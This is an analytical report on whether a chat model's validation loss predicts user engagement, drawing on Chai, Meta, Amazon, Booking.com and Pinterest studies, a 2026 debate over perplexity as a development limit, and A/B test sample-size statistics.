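Best-of-$N$ sampling can raise engagement while worsening loss. A reward model picks one of the chatbot's $N$ replies, so the combined system produces some replies more often than the chatbot alone would. The chatbot's own loss stays the same, but the combined system's loss can get worse.

To work it out, assume that the held-out replies have the same distribution as the chatbot's own and that no two replies get the same score. Let $u$ be the fraction of the chatbot's replies that score lower than a given reply. The system shows that reply if the other $N-1$ draws all score lower, which happens with probability $u^{N-1}$, and any of the $N$ draws could be the reply in question. The system's probability of showing it is therefore

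$$q_N(r) = N u^{N-1}\, p(r)$$

For replies drawn from the data, $u$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the average of $-\ln u$ is 1. The system's loss is therefore higher than the chatbot's by

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_N) = \mathbb{E}_p\left[-\ln\left(N u^{N-1}\right)\right] = N - 1 - \ln N$$

With four draws, this is 1.61 nats per reply, or about 0.03 nats per token if replies are 50 tokens long.

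| $N$ | Added loss per reply (nats) | Added loss per token (nats) | Average percentile of the reply shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.006 | 67 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 0.032 | 80 |
| 8 | 4.92 | 0.098 | 89 |
| 16 | 12.23 | 0.245 | 94 |

The last column gives the reply's rank $u$ among the chatbot's own replies, from 0 for the lowest reward model score to 1 for the highest. Whether engagement rises depends on how well those scores match users' preferences. If the probability that a user answers a reply equals $u$, drawing four replies and sending the highest-scoring one raises the answer rate from 50% to 80%. If the scores are unrelated to what users like, the rate stays at 50%. If the reward model ranks replies in the reverse order of users' preferences, the rate falls to 20%. The added loss is 1.61 nats in all three cases.

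Irvine and colleagues found that conversations on Chai were 6.9% longer with eight draws than with four, and 13.6% longer with sixteen than with four. By the formula, going from four draws to sixteen would raise the system's loss by about 0.2 nats per token, which would raise a perplexity of 10 to about 12.4. A team that scored whole systems by their loss would therefore have rejected the change.

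When its assumptions fail, the formula gives the wrong size for the added loss, and sometimes the wrong sign. The added loss is smaller if many replies get the same score or the chatbot often draws the same reply twice. It can be negative if the held-out replies are better than the chatbot's. With four draws, the system has a lower loss than the chatbot alone if held-out replies typically score above about the 63rd percentile of the chatbot's own replies (taking the geometric mean of $u$). Loss and engagement could then improve together, which fits Baseten's better results when its validation text had already passed the customer's quality test.

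### Rare replies that end conversations

Loss is an average over every token, but most tokens have little effect on whether a user stays. A few replies can matter a lot, such as one where the model forgets the user's name or breaks character in the middle of a story.

Suppose a held-out set has 1,000 replies of 50 tokens each, and two models predict 990 of them equally well. In the other ten, the weaker model gives the real reply a probability about 150 times lower, a difference of 5 nats per reply. The total difference is 50 nats over 50,000 tokens, or 0.001 nats per token. That would raise a perplexity of 10 to about 10.01.

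Now suppose that one in a hundred of the weaker model's replies is bad and makes the user leave. If users leave after 5% of the better model's replies and 6% of the weaker model's, the average conversation falls from 20 replies to about 17. This is a much bigger effect than most A/B tests find, but the difference in loss would be easy to mistake for noise.

Chai's ratings suggest that bad replies have an outsized effect. Users gave four stars, the maximum, to 84% of the replies they rated, and one or two stars to about 5%. Irvine and colleagues trained one reward model to avoid one- and two-star replies and another to pick out four-star replies. The first made conversations 9.8% longer (±2.6), but the second made them only 1.2% longer (±2.5). This evidence is indirect, because people rate replies for many reasons, but it is what one would expect if a few bad replies drive users away.

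Conversely, a few tokens can have an enormous effect on loss even if users would barely notice the difference. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every word that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite if the held-out text includes "zebra". Yet it could be extremely capable, and a user might chat with it for weeks without noticing anything odd.

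### Conversations that the model has shaped

When a developer computes validation loss, the model receives a real conversation up to some point and predicts what comes next. A bad prediction does not affect later ones, because each prediction starts from the real text. In a live chat, the model's own replies become part of the conversation, and its next reply has to build on them.

Small faults can therefore grow over a conversation. Suppose a chatbot has a 2% chance of starting to repeat itself after each reply, and never stops once it starts. After 50 replies, it would be repeating itself in 64% of conversations. Held-out conversations between people contain few such loops, so the loss on them would be a poor measure of whether the chatbot could get out of one. This may be why perplexity did not reflect Meena's tendency to repeat itself.

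Longer conversations also weaken the guarantee from Pinsker's inequality. Some outcomes, such as whether a user comes back the next day, may depend on the whole conversation. If users react to each reply in the same way as in the held-out data, the divergence of a whole conversation is the sum of the divergences of its replies. For a conversation with $n$ replies and a divergence of $k$ nats per reply, the bound becomes

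$$\left|E(q) - E(p)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{nk}{2}}$$

If the divergence is 0.02 nats per reply, the bound is 0.10 for one reply, 0.32 for ten and 1.00 for a hundred. A model that is almost indistinguishable from the data in any one reply could therefore still have a completely different return rate among its heaviest users.

### Unsuitable held-out text

A low validation loss means that a model closely imitates the text chosen for the validation set. If Chai had used a validation set of ordinary conversations, a blander chatbot would probably have had a lower loss than the one fine-tuned on novels.

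Logs from the product come from the right users and cover the right subjects, but the company's existing chatbot wrote one side of each conversation. Chai's public data set, for example, has 50 million partial conversations that each end with a response from its chatbot. If a developer computes loss on such responses, the system that wrote them will have the lowest possible loss. Any new model that behaves differently will have a higher loss, even if users would like it more.

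The developer could instead compute loss on the users' messages, which people wrote. That would measure how well the model predicts users, but in the product the model writes the chatbot's responses. The developer could also keep only the chatbot responses that led to long conversations or return visits. This would give the model better text to imitate, but because the developer would be using engagement data to choose that text, some of the proxy's success in predicting engagement would come from the choice.

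Some evidence suggests that the exact text matters less when models are very different. Ivanov measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, on three mixes of data: web text, code and miscellaneous text. Perplexities on the three mixes were strongly correlated, though those on individual datasets sometimes agreed less well. A much stronger model tends to predict all kinds of text better. But this is not much help to a team comparing twenty similar checkpoints, because a checkpoint that predicts novels slightly better might well predict dialogue slightly worse.

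### Slower replies

Developers often lower validation loss by training a larger model. On the same hardware, a larger model usually takes longer to generate each token, and users may lose patience.

In Chai's test of added delay, one extra second reduced mean conversation length by 3.01%, and two extra seconds reduced it by 6.10%. Irvine and colleagues give no margins of error for these results. Most of their comparable tests had margins of one to three percentage points, so these results may be imprecise, especially the one for one second. Doubling the delay roughly doubled the effect, which gives some reassurance.

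If these figures are right, a larger model that takes two seconds longer to reply has to make conversations about 6.5% longer through better replies to offset the delay. The same delay would also cancel almost all of the gain Chai got from drawing eight replies instead of four. The company stayed with four as a compromise between quality, cost and speed.

Delay may matter less in other products. Tan and Yin (2026) ran a controlled experiment in which people used a language model for creative tasks or advice and waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each response to begin. The wait made little difference to how people used the model, and those who waited two seconds rated the responses as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer. But participants in an experiment have a task to finish, while someone chatting with a fictional character for fun can close the app. A company would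 have to run its own test to find out how a slower model affects engagement.

### Training after pretraining

Reinforcement learning also favors high-scoring replies, but it does so by changing the chatbot's weights, so the chatbot's own validation loss can rise.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much the loss changes. Suppose that the reward model's scores for the chatbot's replies follow a bell curve, and that training shifts the whole curve up by $k$ standard deviations without changing the mix of replies at each score. If the held-out text matches the original chatbot's replies, the loss rises by $k^2/2$ nats per reply. Raising the average score by one standard deviation would therefore raise the loss by half a nat per reply, or 0.01 nats per token for a 50-token reply. Lowering the average score by one standard deviation would raise the loss by the same amount, so the change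 in loss measures how far the model has moved but not whether users will like the new replies. A reward model's scores can also keep rising after engagement has stalled. Real training changes length, tone and formatting too, which would probably raise the loss further.

A developer who looks only at pretraining loss will see no change, because it is measured before any of this training. Engagement can still differ between models with the same pretraining loss. Chai's usual chatbot and another called Pygmalion were both fine-tuned versions of GPT-J, so they had the same pretraining loss. Irvine and colleagues found that, with no reward model on either, conversations with Pygmalion were 16.4% longer (±2.7) than those with the usual chatbot. A developer could compute each version's loss after fine-tuning, but the paper does not compare those losses.

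### The dispute over perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026, the two leading AI companies argued publicly about a similar problem involving capability rather than engagement. The figures they published show how far a model can change while its pretraining loss stays the same.

In November, Pachocki argued that perplexity should inform shared safety standards. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes a proposal to limit AI development using perplexity as the shared metric. Each developer would promise not to go below a certain loss until it was better at understanding and monitoring its models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, explains why OpenAI favored this measure. Perplexity covers a wide range of abilities in a single number and doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmarks do.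 It can also indicate abilities that nobody has tested for yet, and it is available before reinforcement learning begins.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December that loss is "an excellent research tool" that researchers can use to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

First, loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the pretraining loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

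| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 clearly has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, but it scores lower than o1 and o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Faisal quotes Kaplan as concluding that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability "but not an upper bound". A model with low loss will be at least fairly capable, but further training may make a model with higher loss even more capable.

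Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss barely changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make loss look worse without making their products worse. According to 机器之心, his examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other objectives alongside next-token prediction, and testing on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for pretraining loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing by raising it. But it could lower a capability score only by releasing a worse product or lying.

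A company that uses loss to pick a chatbot has the opposite incentive, because it wants loss to be low, but Kaplan's examples still matter to it. If changing the learning rate can raise loss without affecting the finished model, then two checkpoints from different training recipes can differ in loss for reasons users would never notice. Comparing checkpoints from the same recipe avoids much of this problem.

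The third objection, about safety, is that a limit on pretraining could push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as one part of a wider system of limits. They note that Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity doesn't measure progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare across companies.

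Loss looks like a better proxy in Anthropic's more recent figures. 机器之心 gives a loss and a capability score for seven of the company's models from June to November 2026, four of them released and three internal. The model with the lower loss has the higher score in 20 of the 21 pairs. The exception is Opus 5.5, which scored 177.4 with a loss of 0.243, while an internal model from August scored 175.8 with a loss of 0.238. Both measures improved over those months, so part of the agreement may come from pretraining and post-training getting better at the same time. Still, the result suggests that loss can rank one company's models well when they were all developed in the same period.

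Predicting the size of an improvement is harder. In an analysis cited by the same article, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about four to ten times faster since early 2026. Growth in capability scores had sped up much less, so a given drop in loss did not always bring the same gain in capability.

Even if lower loss makes a model more capable, users may not talk to it for longer. A person who needs help with a spreadsheet might get the answer from a stronger model in two messages instead of ten. The improvement would then reduce mean conversation length, but it might also make the person more likely to come back the next day.

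## Has anyone compared offline quality with engagement in live products?

No published study appears to report both validation loss and engagement in a randomized test for several chat models. Chat companies have published live results for other changes, such as using a better reward model or mixing several chatbots. Shopping, travel and advertising companies have compared offline scores with live tests and found anything from almost perfect agreement to none.

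### Chat studies that could have included loss

Several studies tested models on live users but did not include validation loss. Li and colleagues at Meta compared offline scores with live results for 489 pairs of versions, but the scores came from a trained classifier, AI judges and rule-based checkers. Nie and colleagues report A/B tests of eight successive character chatbots alongside a reward model's scores. They don't report validation loss either.

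Nie and colleagues give capability scores for the seventh version, the last before the public launch. It did worse than Llama 3 70B on all eight tests, with the largest drops in short programming tasks (from 86.0% to 66.6%) and difficult math (from 68.0% to 50.5%). Yet people liked each version more. The chatbot's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh. Small A/B tests of the second, third and fourth versions also showed higher engagement, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. These results suggest that a chatbot can become more appealing without becoming more capable. They don't prove that users preferred a less capable model, because Meta reports no test of the original Llama on users.

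Meta also raised engagement breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version by letting users ask a character for pictures. This gain could not have been forecast from any measure of text prediction.

An older project, described by Shuster and colleagues at Facebook in 2020, comes closer to the missing study. People talked to chatbots in a role-playing game, and the researchers retrained the chatbots on those conversations. Both automatic metrics and engagement improved as the project went on. But each round of retraining also used more conversations, which could have improved both measures even if the metrics can't predict which of two similar models is more engaging.

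A platform for role-playing chatbots had the best data for testing whether validation loss predicts engagement. In *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied 53 pairs of models with different retention rates in A/B tests. The models differed in their base model (Llama or Mistral) and further training, so their validation losses would have differed too. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,000 conversations from each model and scored them on nine features, but they did not compute validation loss.

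The biggest difference was that models with better retention wrote longer replies. They also described actions and surroundings more often, expressed more personal feelings and opinions, and stayed closer to their character's personality. Varied vocabulary, empathy, initiative and accuracy about the character's biography made no clear difference. The models with better retention even repeated themselves more, mostly when describing what a character was doing.

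Validation loss probably would not have reflected much of this, since it doesn't measure the length of a model's own replies. A model with lower loss might make fewer mistakes about a character's biography, but users did not seem to mind small ones.

The 53 pairs were not a random sample, because a pair qualified only if one model had higher retention on at least six of seven days. If each day were a coin toss, two identical models would qualify one time in eight, so some pairs may have qualified by chance. Including those pairs would tend to hide real differences between the models rather than create false ones. A bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues tested each feature separately. Longer replies may keep users coming back, or they may just be common among models that are better in other ways.

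### Chai's reward models

Chai's experiments come closer to a dose-response test, in which researchers vary one factor and measure how engagement changes. Chai varied the reward model that chose among the chatbot's replies and kept the chatbot itself the same.

Irvine and colleagues trained a small reward model on between 62,000 and 24 million rows, each containing a chatbot response and the conversation before it. They then measured how much longer conversations became than with no reward model. The gain rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of rows:

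$$\text{gain in mean conversation length (\%)} \approx 11.4\,\log_{10}(\text{rows}) - 50.3$$

Increasing the data tenfold therefore added 11.4 percentage points (±1.0), and doubling it added about 3.4. The formula gives a gain of 4% for the smallest data set and 34% for the largest, but the actual gain with 24 million rows was about 50%. Most of the difference arose because Chai had started giving the reward model the last 256 tokens of the conversation instead of the last three exchanges, which added about 14 points.

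Making the reward model larger helped less:

| Reward model parameters | Gain in mean conversation length |
|---|---|
| 124 million | 28.0% (±1.3) |
| 355 million | 29.7% (±1.3) |
| 774 million | 33.0% (±1.3) |
| 1.5 billion | 32.8% (±1.3) |

On average, ten times as many parameters added 5.0 points (±1.1), less than half the effect of ten times as much data. The last doubling in model size added nothing. In a blog post about the same work, Chai Research also reports no benefit from a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

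The type of reward model mattered too. Chai trained one with 355 million parameters, based on Facebook's pretrained language model RoBERTa, on 90,000 rows of data. It lengthened conversations by 3.3%. Chai trained another, based on GPT-2 and with about a third as many parameters, on 125,000 rows. That one lengthened conversations by 8.8%. By the formula above, the extra data would account for less than two percentage points of the difference.

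The chatbot's validation loss was the same in all of these tests, so it could not have predicted any of the gains. The reward model's classifier loss might have predicted them better. More training data usually reduces a classifier's error on new examples, and Chai used that error to choose when to stop training each reward model. But Irvine and colleagues do not plot this error against conversation length. Such a plot would also need to compare only reward models trained on the same label, because those that predicted whether the user would continue produced much larger gains than those that predicted whether the user would ask for a new reply (51% versus 21%, both with 12 million rows).

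Chai could have tested validation loss on the chatbots themselves when it compared a model fine-tuned on ordinary dialogue with one fine-tuned on novels. It found the dialogue model's replies blander, but Irvine and colleagues give no losses, ratings or A/B results for the comparison, so the finding is only the developers' impression. Chai seems to have gone back to dialogue soon afterwards, since Lu and colleagues describe the small models in its next major experiment as fine-tuned on conversational data. The bland replies may have been due to the particular conversations Chai first used.

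Pygmalion, the differently fine-tuned version of GPT-J, lengthened conversations by 16.4% without a reward model. With Chai's reward model, conversations were 36.9% longer using the usual chatbot and 54.3% longer using Pygmalion. The two improvements almost exactly added up, so Pygmalion's advantage was about the same with or without the reward model. If this is typical, a proxy that correctly ranked chatbots without a reward model would still rank them correctly once a reward model was choosing their replies.

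The tests were large but short. Most tracked users for 12 hours, or longer if they had fewer than 20,000 sessions by then. Chai Research says its main goal is for new users to still be active on day 30, and that it uses conversation length as a faster substitute.

The preprint is also unfinished. It has placeholders for one gain ("X%"), one margin of error ("±X%") and a section number ("section X"), repeats a whole table, and still contains a note from one author to another about adding a line of discussion. The missing margin of error makes the 13.6% gain from drawing sixteen replies instead of four harder to rely on. These gaps don't affect the main results, because the slopes for data and model size have margins of error.

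### Three small models against a large one

In 2023, the obvious way to lower validation loss was to use a bigger model. Chai's next major experiment tested whether users preferred talking to one big model or a mixture of small ones.

Lu and colleagues combined three small chatbots into a system called Blended, which picks one at random to write each reply. The three were Pygmalion and Chai's own model, with 6 billion parameters each, and Vicuna, with 13 billion. Each chatbot receives the whole conversation, including replies the others wrote. The large model was OpenAI's Davinci, a version of GPT-3.5 with 175 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues call it ChatGPT in the abstract, but Chai did not test the ChatGPT product.

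Chai randomly assigned new users to one of the five systems and followed them for 30 days. The table compares each system with Pygmalion on engagement, meaning the share of the group that was chatting at a given time. "Early" is the system's advantage at the start, and "trend" is how quickly that advantage grew.

| System | Parameters | Computing cost | Early engagement | Engagement trend | Early retention | Retention trend |
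|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pygmalion | 6 billion | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chai | 6 billion | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna | 13 billion | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Blended | 25 billion in total | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 29.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | blank | 0.3 |

Blended had the highest engagement at about a twentieth of GPT-3.5's computing cost. Lu and colleagues report that it also beat GPT-3.5 on retention.

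A proxy that favored larger models would have predicted some of these results. GPT-3.5 was more engaging than any of the small models alone. But Vicuna, with twice as many parameters as either of the other small models, was no more engaging than Chai's model and had worse retention at first. The proxy also would not have predicted that the three small models, taking turns, would do better than a model seven times as large as all of them together.

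Validation loss would probably not have predicted this result either. Blended gives a held-out reply the average of the three models' probabilities, so its loss cannot be higher than the average of their losses. It can be at most $\ln 3$, or 1.1 nats per reply, higher than the best model's loss, which is about 0.02 nats per token for a 50-token reply. Blended's loss could be lower than all three models' losses if they were good at predicting very different replies. Otherwise, it would be close to the loss of a single small model, and GPT-3.5, which had far more parameters and training, would probably have had a lower loss on most text.

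However, the experiment did not isolate the effect of model size. Chai had fine-tuned the small models on conversations and used a reward model to choose their replies, and Lu and colleagues don't describe doing either for GPT-3.5. Its lower engagement may show only that a general-purpose model does worse on a role-playing app than models adapted to it. They also don't report how quickly each system replied. GPT-3.5 ran through OpenAI's service, and if it was a second or two slower, the delay alone could have reduced its engagement somewhat.

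The reporting is too loose for precise conclusions. The text describes results at day 20 with at least 10,000 users per group, but a figure caption lists day 30 and 5,000 users per group. None of the results has a margin of error. If 10% of users were still active at the end, two groups of 5,000 could show a relative difference in retention of about 12% by chance, and two groups of 10,000 about 8%.

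The table's units are also unclear. According to the paper's formula, the early advantage and the trend describe the logarithm of the engagement ratio, but Blended's figures would then make it almost 3,000 times as engaging as Pygmalion on day 20. The sizes of the differences can't be right, though the order of the systems may be.

Despite this experiment, Chai Research still believes in better and bigger models. On its *Applied Research* page, it attributes all of its growth to better AI and calls it well known that scaling up language models improves them. In its blog post, it claims that improving its language models directly improves engagement and retention. Neither source gives a measure of "better" that doesn't depend on users. If a better model is one that users engage with more, the claim that better models improve engagement is true by definition and doesn't help a team choose a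 checkpoint.

### Shopping, travel and advertising

Companies that rank products or choose ads also have to decide which models to test on users. Among them, the most favorable result for offline scores comes from Amazon. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of models that order products in search results.

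For the live test, Amazon used interleaving, which shows each customer a single list that merges results from two models. Amazon then compared how many purchases came from each model's results. Interleaving needs far fewer customers than an A/B test because each customer effectively compares both models.

For the offline test, Wang and colleagues replayed about two million real searches and scored each model by how near the top it put the products that customers had bought. One of their main scores was normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). It gives the product in position $j$ a weight of

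$$\frac{1}{\log_2(1+j)}$$

so a purchased product counts fully in first place, 63% in second place and 29% in tenth. The total is then divided by the highest total that any ordering of the same products could get.

The model with the higher NDCG did better in the live test in 107 of the 114 pairs (94%). It won 98 of the 101 pairs where the difference was statistically significant (97%), but was ahead in only nine of the other 13.

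Wang and colleagues also tried a slightly different score, which rated products by their estimated probability of purchase, based on how often customers bought them when they appeared. It did much worse, agreeing with the live result in only 62% to 75% of the 114 pairs. Yet it was just as good at telling models apart, with significant differences between 98% or 99% of all possible pairs. A score can therefore show a significant difference between two models and still rank them in the wrong order. Validation loss on a large test set is also very precise, but that precision is no evidence that users will notice the difference.

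Booking.com found no clear correlation between offline improvements and business results. *150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2019) covers about 150 uses of machine learning on the travel site. Dozens of teams built the models and tested them in randomized trials, according to a talk summary from MLOps Community. One lesson is that a model's performance is not the same as its value to the business. In 23 comparisons of a new model with an existing one, improvements in offline score and in the business metric had a correlation of −0.1. The 90% confidence interval was −0.45 to 0.27, so a modest positive relationship is possible but a strong one is unlikely.

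Pinterest had a similar result with prediction error, which is more like validation loss. Its engineers built new models to predict which ads would lead to purchases and other valuable actions. According to daily.dev's *Bridging the Gap*, the models' offline error fell by 20% to 45%, but A/B tests showed no improvement or a decline.

Part of the cause was that the live models lacked some useful inputs that were available in the training logs and the offline test. The live system also sometimes matched users with ads by comparing numerical summaries from different versions of a model. sysdesign-wiki's *Pinterest — Bridging the Gap* (2026) reports that this mismatch hurt the more complex models most. Fixing the inputs would not have solved everything, because these models handle only an early stage of choosing ads, and even a correct prediction there may not change what advertisers pay for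 each sale.

The position paper *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) treats Booking.com's and Pinterest's experience as common. It states that simple offline scores often correlate poorly with the online results companies care about, and proposes testing recommenders on simulated users instead.

*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth and colleagues, 2020) compared offline scores with online performance for eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. Offline scores correlated with how well the recommenders performed once simulated users started responding to them. But further improvements in the scores brought diminishing gains in performance, and the ranking of the recommenders depended on how much initial data they had. Krauth and colleagues also cite conflicting studies of live systems. Some found that offline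 and online results disagreed, while another predicted online performance fairly well by combining several offline metrics.

### Why the results disagree

Amazon's offline score and its live test both counted purchases. When Wang and colleagues used estimated probabilities in the score, which moved it slightly further from actual purchases, its agreement with the live tests fell sharply, even though the models, searches and live tests stayed the same. This is the clearest sign that an offline score works best when it measures almost the same thing as the live test.

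The Amazon and Booking.com studies also used different tests. Wang and colleagues at Amazon counted how often the score picked the right winner. Bernardi and colleagues at Booking.com used a harder test, checking whether larger improvements in the score brought larger improvements in business results.

The existing models also matter, because Booking.com compared new models with ones that had already proved their value in an earlier trial. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that a model can reach a point where greater accuracy brings no more business, which fits the diminishing returns in Krauth and colleagues' simulations. Learning roughly which hotels someone might like helps a travel site much more than refining an already good guess.

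Pinterest got its result because its offline test did not reproduce the conditions on the site. That kind of failure is weak evidence about whether low error is useful in principle, but it does mean that a company can't assume an offline improvement will hold in a live product.

A company could also test which offline scores predict what users do. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, developed a way to do this at the German retailer Otto. They use one model that can produce different trade-offs between offline scores, and test each trade-off on a different group of users. If one group buys more, the company learns which score to favor. Using a single model avoids comparing models that differ in many other ways.

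### How far this applies to chat

The 97% agreement at Amazon is not evidence for validation loss, because the equivalent score in a chat product would be based on whether users replied or came back, and validation loss does not measure what users did. Pinterest's models did predict user behavior, but a large drop in their error did not help. A drop in a chatbot's error at predicting text is unlikely to be a more reliable guide.

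Chat is also harder to test offline because a new chatbot will usually write replies that no user has seen. If a customer bought a kettle yesterday, Amazon can check whether a new model would have ranked that kettle higher. A chatbot company has no logged reactions to the new replies, so it has to guess how users would have reacted, and the rest of the conversation might also have been different.

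Pinterest's problem with mismatched conditions probably applies to chat models too. A team might compute validation loss on full conversations, then release a product that cuts off the oldest messages to save money, adds hidden instructions for a character, or runs a compressed version of the model. Any of these could change how well the model performs for users without changing the measured loss.

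Purchases are also easier to trace to a cause than retention is. A purchase usually follows soon after a search, so Amazon can link it to a particular list of products. Retention depends on days or weeks of conversation, and no single reply clearly causes it.

Chat companies cannot easily use Amazon's interleaving either. The equivalent would be to have two chatbots take turns in the same conversation and measure which one's replies people answered more often. Blended did almost exactly this, and the mixture was more engaging than any of the individual chatbots. If a user came back the next day, the company could not tell which chatbot was the reason, or whether the user would have returned after talking to only one of them.

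## What can A/B tests establish about the link?

An A/B test can show that users stay longer with one chat model than with another. Because the company assigns users at random, a clear difference in engagement must come from the models. But the test can't show by itself that users stayed because the model had a lower validation loss, since the company doesn't vary loss independently of the model's training data, size, style and speed.

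Seven of the eight versions of its character chatbot that Meta tested after launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Between versions, Nie and colleagues rebuilt the training data and reward models, then repeated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Even if validation loss had also fallen with each version, any of those changes could have caused the higher engagement.

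A team that only wants to choose between checkpoints may not need to know why lower loss goes with higher engagement. Loss can help predict engagement without affecting it, just as a barometer helps forecast rain without causing it. The reason matters when the team changes how it builds models. If better training data both lowered loss and raised engagement in the past, lowering loss with a bigger model might not raise engagement.

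Mixing models built in different ways can even reverse the apparent link. Take two checkpoints from each of two training recipes, with invented numbers:

| Model | Validation loss (nats per token) | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe A, early | 2.50 | 10.0% |
| Recipe A, late | 2.45 | 10.2% |
| Recipe B, early | 2.40 | 9.6% |
| Recipe B, late | 2.35 | 9.8% |

Within each recipe, the checkpoint with lower loss has higher retention. Across all four models, though, higher loss goes with higher retention (a correlation of 0.6), because recipe B has lower loss but also some other feature that users dislike. The pattern within recipes is relevant when the team is choosing a checkpoint, and the pattern across models when it is choosing a recipe.

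### How many users does a comparison need?

Suppose a company compares two models on day-30 retention. If $p$ is the usual retention rate and $\delta$ is the smallest difference the company wants to detect, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

users. The difference between two measured rates has a standard error of $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, and $2 \times 2.8^2$ is roughly 16.

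At 10% retention, a 3% relative lift means going from 10.0% to 10.3%, so $\delta$ is 0.003 and each arm needs 160,000 users. Halving the difference quadruples the number of users needed, and detecting a 1% lift would take 1.44 million per arm. With 10,000 users per arm, the smallest difference the company could reliably detect is 1.2 percentage points, a relative lift of 12%. Neighboring checkpoints from one training run are unlikely to differ by that much.

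Testing all twenty checkpoints at 160,000 users each would take 3.2 million users. Smaller arms would make the winner hard to trust. If all twenty were equally good and each had 10,000 users, the top scorer would still appear to have about 5.6% better retention than the average by chance. With 160,000 users each, that gap would be about 1.4%.

### The sample is the models

Adding users to an A/B test makes the comparison of two models more precise, but it adds little evidence about whether lower loss generally predicts higher engagement. Each model supplies one data point, its loss and its engagement. If a company gave two models ten million users each and the one with lower loss had higher engagement, loss would have predicted one comparison correctly, which a useless proxy would do half of the time.

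The number of models therefore limits how precisely A/B tests can estimate the link. Suppose the correlation between lower loss and higher retention is 0.6 across the models tested. With eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.92, which includes zero correlation. With 20 models it runs from 0.21 to 0.82, and with 100 from 0.46 to 0.71.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they use a quick measurement in place of a slow one, because each clinical trial supplies one data point. *Evaluation of surrogacy in the multi-trial setting based on information theory* simulated sets of trials in which the effect on the quick measurement explained 90% of the variation in the effect on the true outcome. With five trials of 60 patients, the typical 95% interval for that percentage ran from 40% to nearly 100%. Increasing each trial to 300 patients raised the lower end only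 to 50%. With ten trials of 60 patients, the interval was no narrower than with five, running from 35% to 98%.

Past A/B tests can also make the link look weaker than it is, because companies tend to test models with similar losses. A model with a poor loss rarely reaches users. If loss has a correlation of 0.8 with retention across all the models a company builds, but the models it tests vary only half as much in loss, the correlation among the tested models would be about 0.55.

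Counting comparisons instead of models makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because comparisons that share a control group also share its sampling error. Suppose twenty candidates share one control group, and its measured retention is too low by chance. All twenty candidates will then look better than they are, and a proxy that predicted twenty improvements would seem right twenty times because of one accident. With groups of equal size, the sampling errors of any two of these comparisons have a correlation of 0.5, because the control group contributes half of the variance in each.

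Error in a shared control does less damage to a ranking, because it shifts all twenty candidates by the same amount. But the 190 pairs that twenty checkpoints form come from only twenty measurements. Li and colleagues had a similar problem at Meta, where their 489 contrasts came from 27 experiments, so they estimated their uncertainty by resampling whole experiments.

### What noise does to a correlation

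Even if loss predicted engagement well, a company might not see it, because random error in measured engagement weakens the correlation. Let $V$ be the variance of the models' true retention rates and $N$ the variance that comes from having a limited number of users. If the true correlation is $\rho$, the company should expect to observe

$$r = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{V}{V+N}}$$

The fraction under the root is the reliability of the engagement measure. It is 1 if the measured differences between models are all real and 0 if they are all due to chance.

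The table assumes that true retention averages 10%, that its standard deviation between checkpoints is 1% of that average, and that its true correlation with lower loss is 0.8. The last two columns show what is needed for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation.

| Users per arm | Reliability | Expected correlation | Models needed | Total users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.25 | about 120 | 1.2 million |
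| 40,000 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 38 | 1.5 million |
| 160,000 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 17 | 2.7 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 11 | 11 million |

With 10,000 users per arm, a strong proxy would look like a weak one. The table also suggests that a company with plenty of models should test many of them on a modest number of users each, because that takes fewer users in total.

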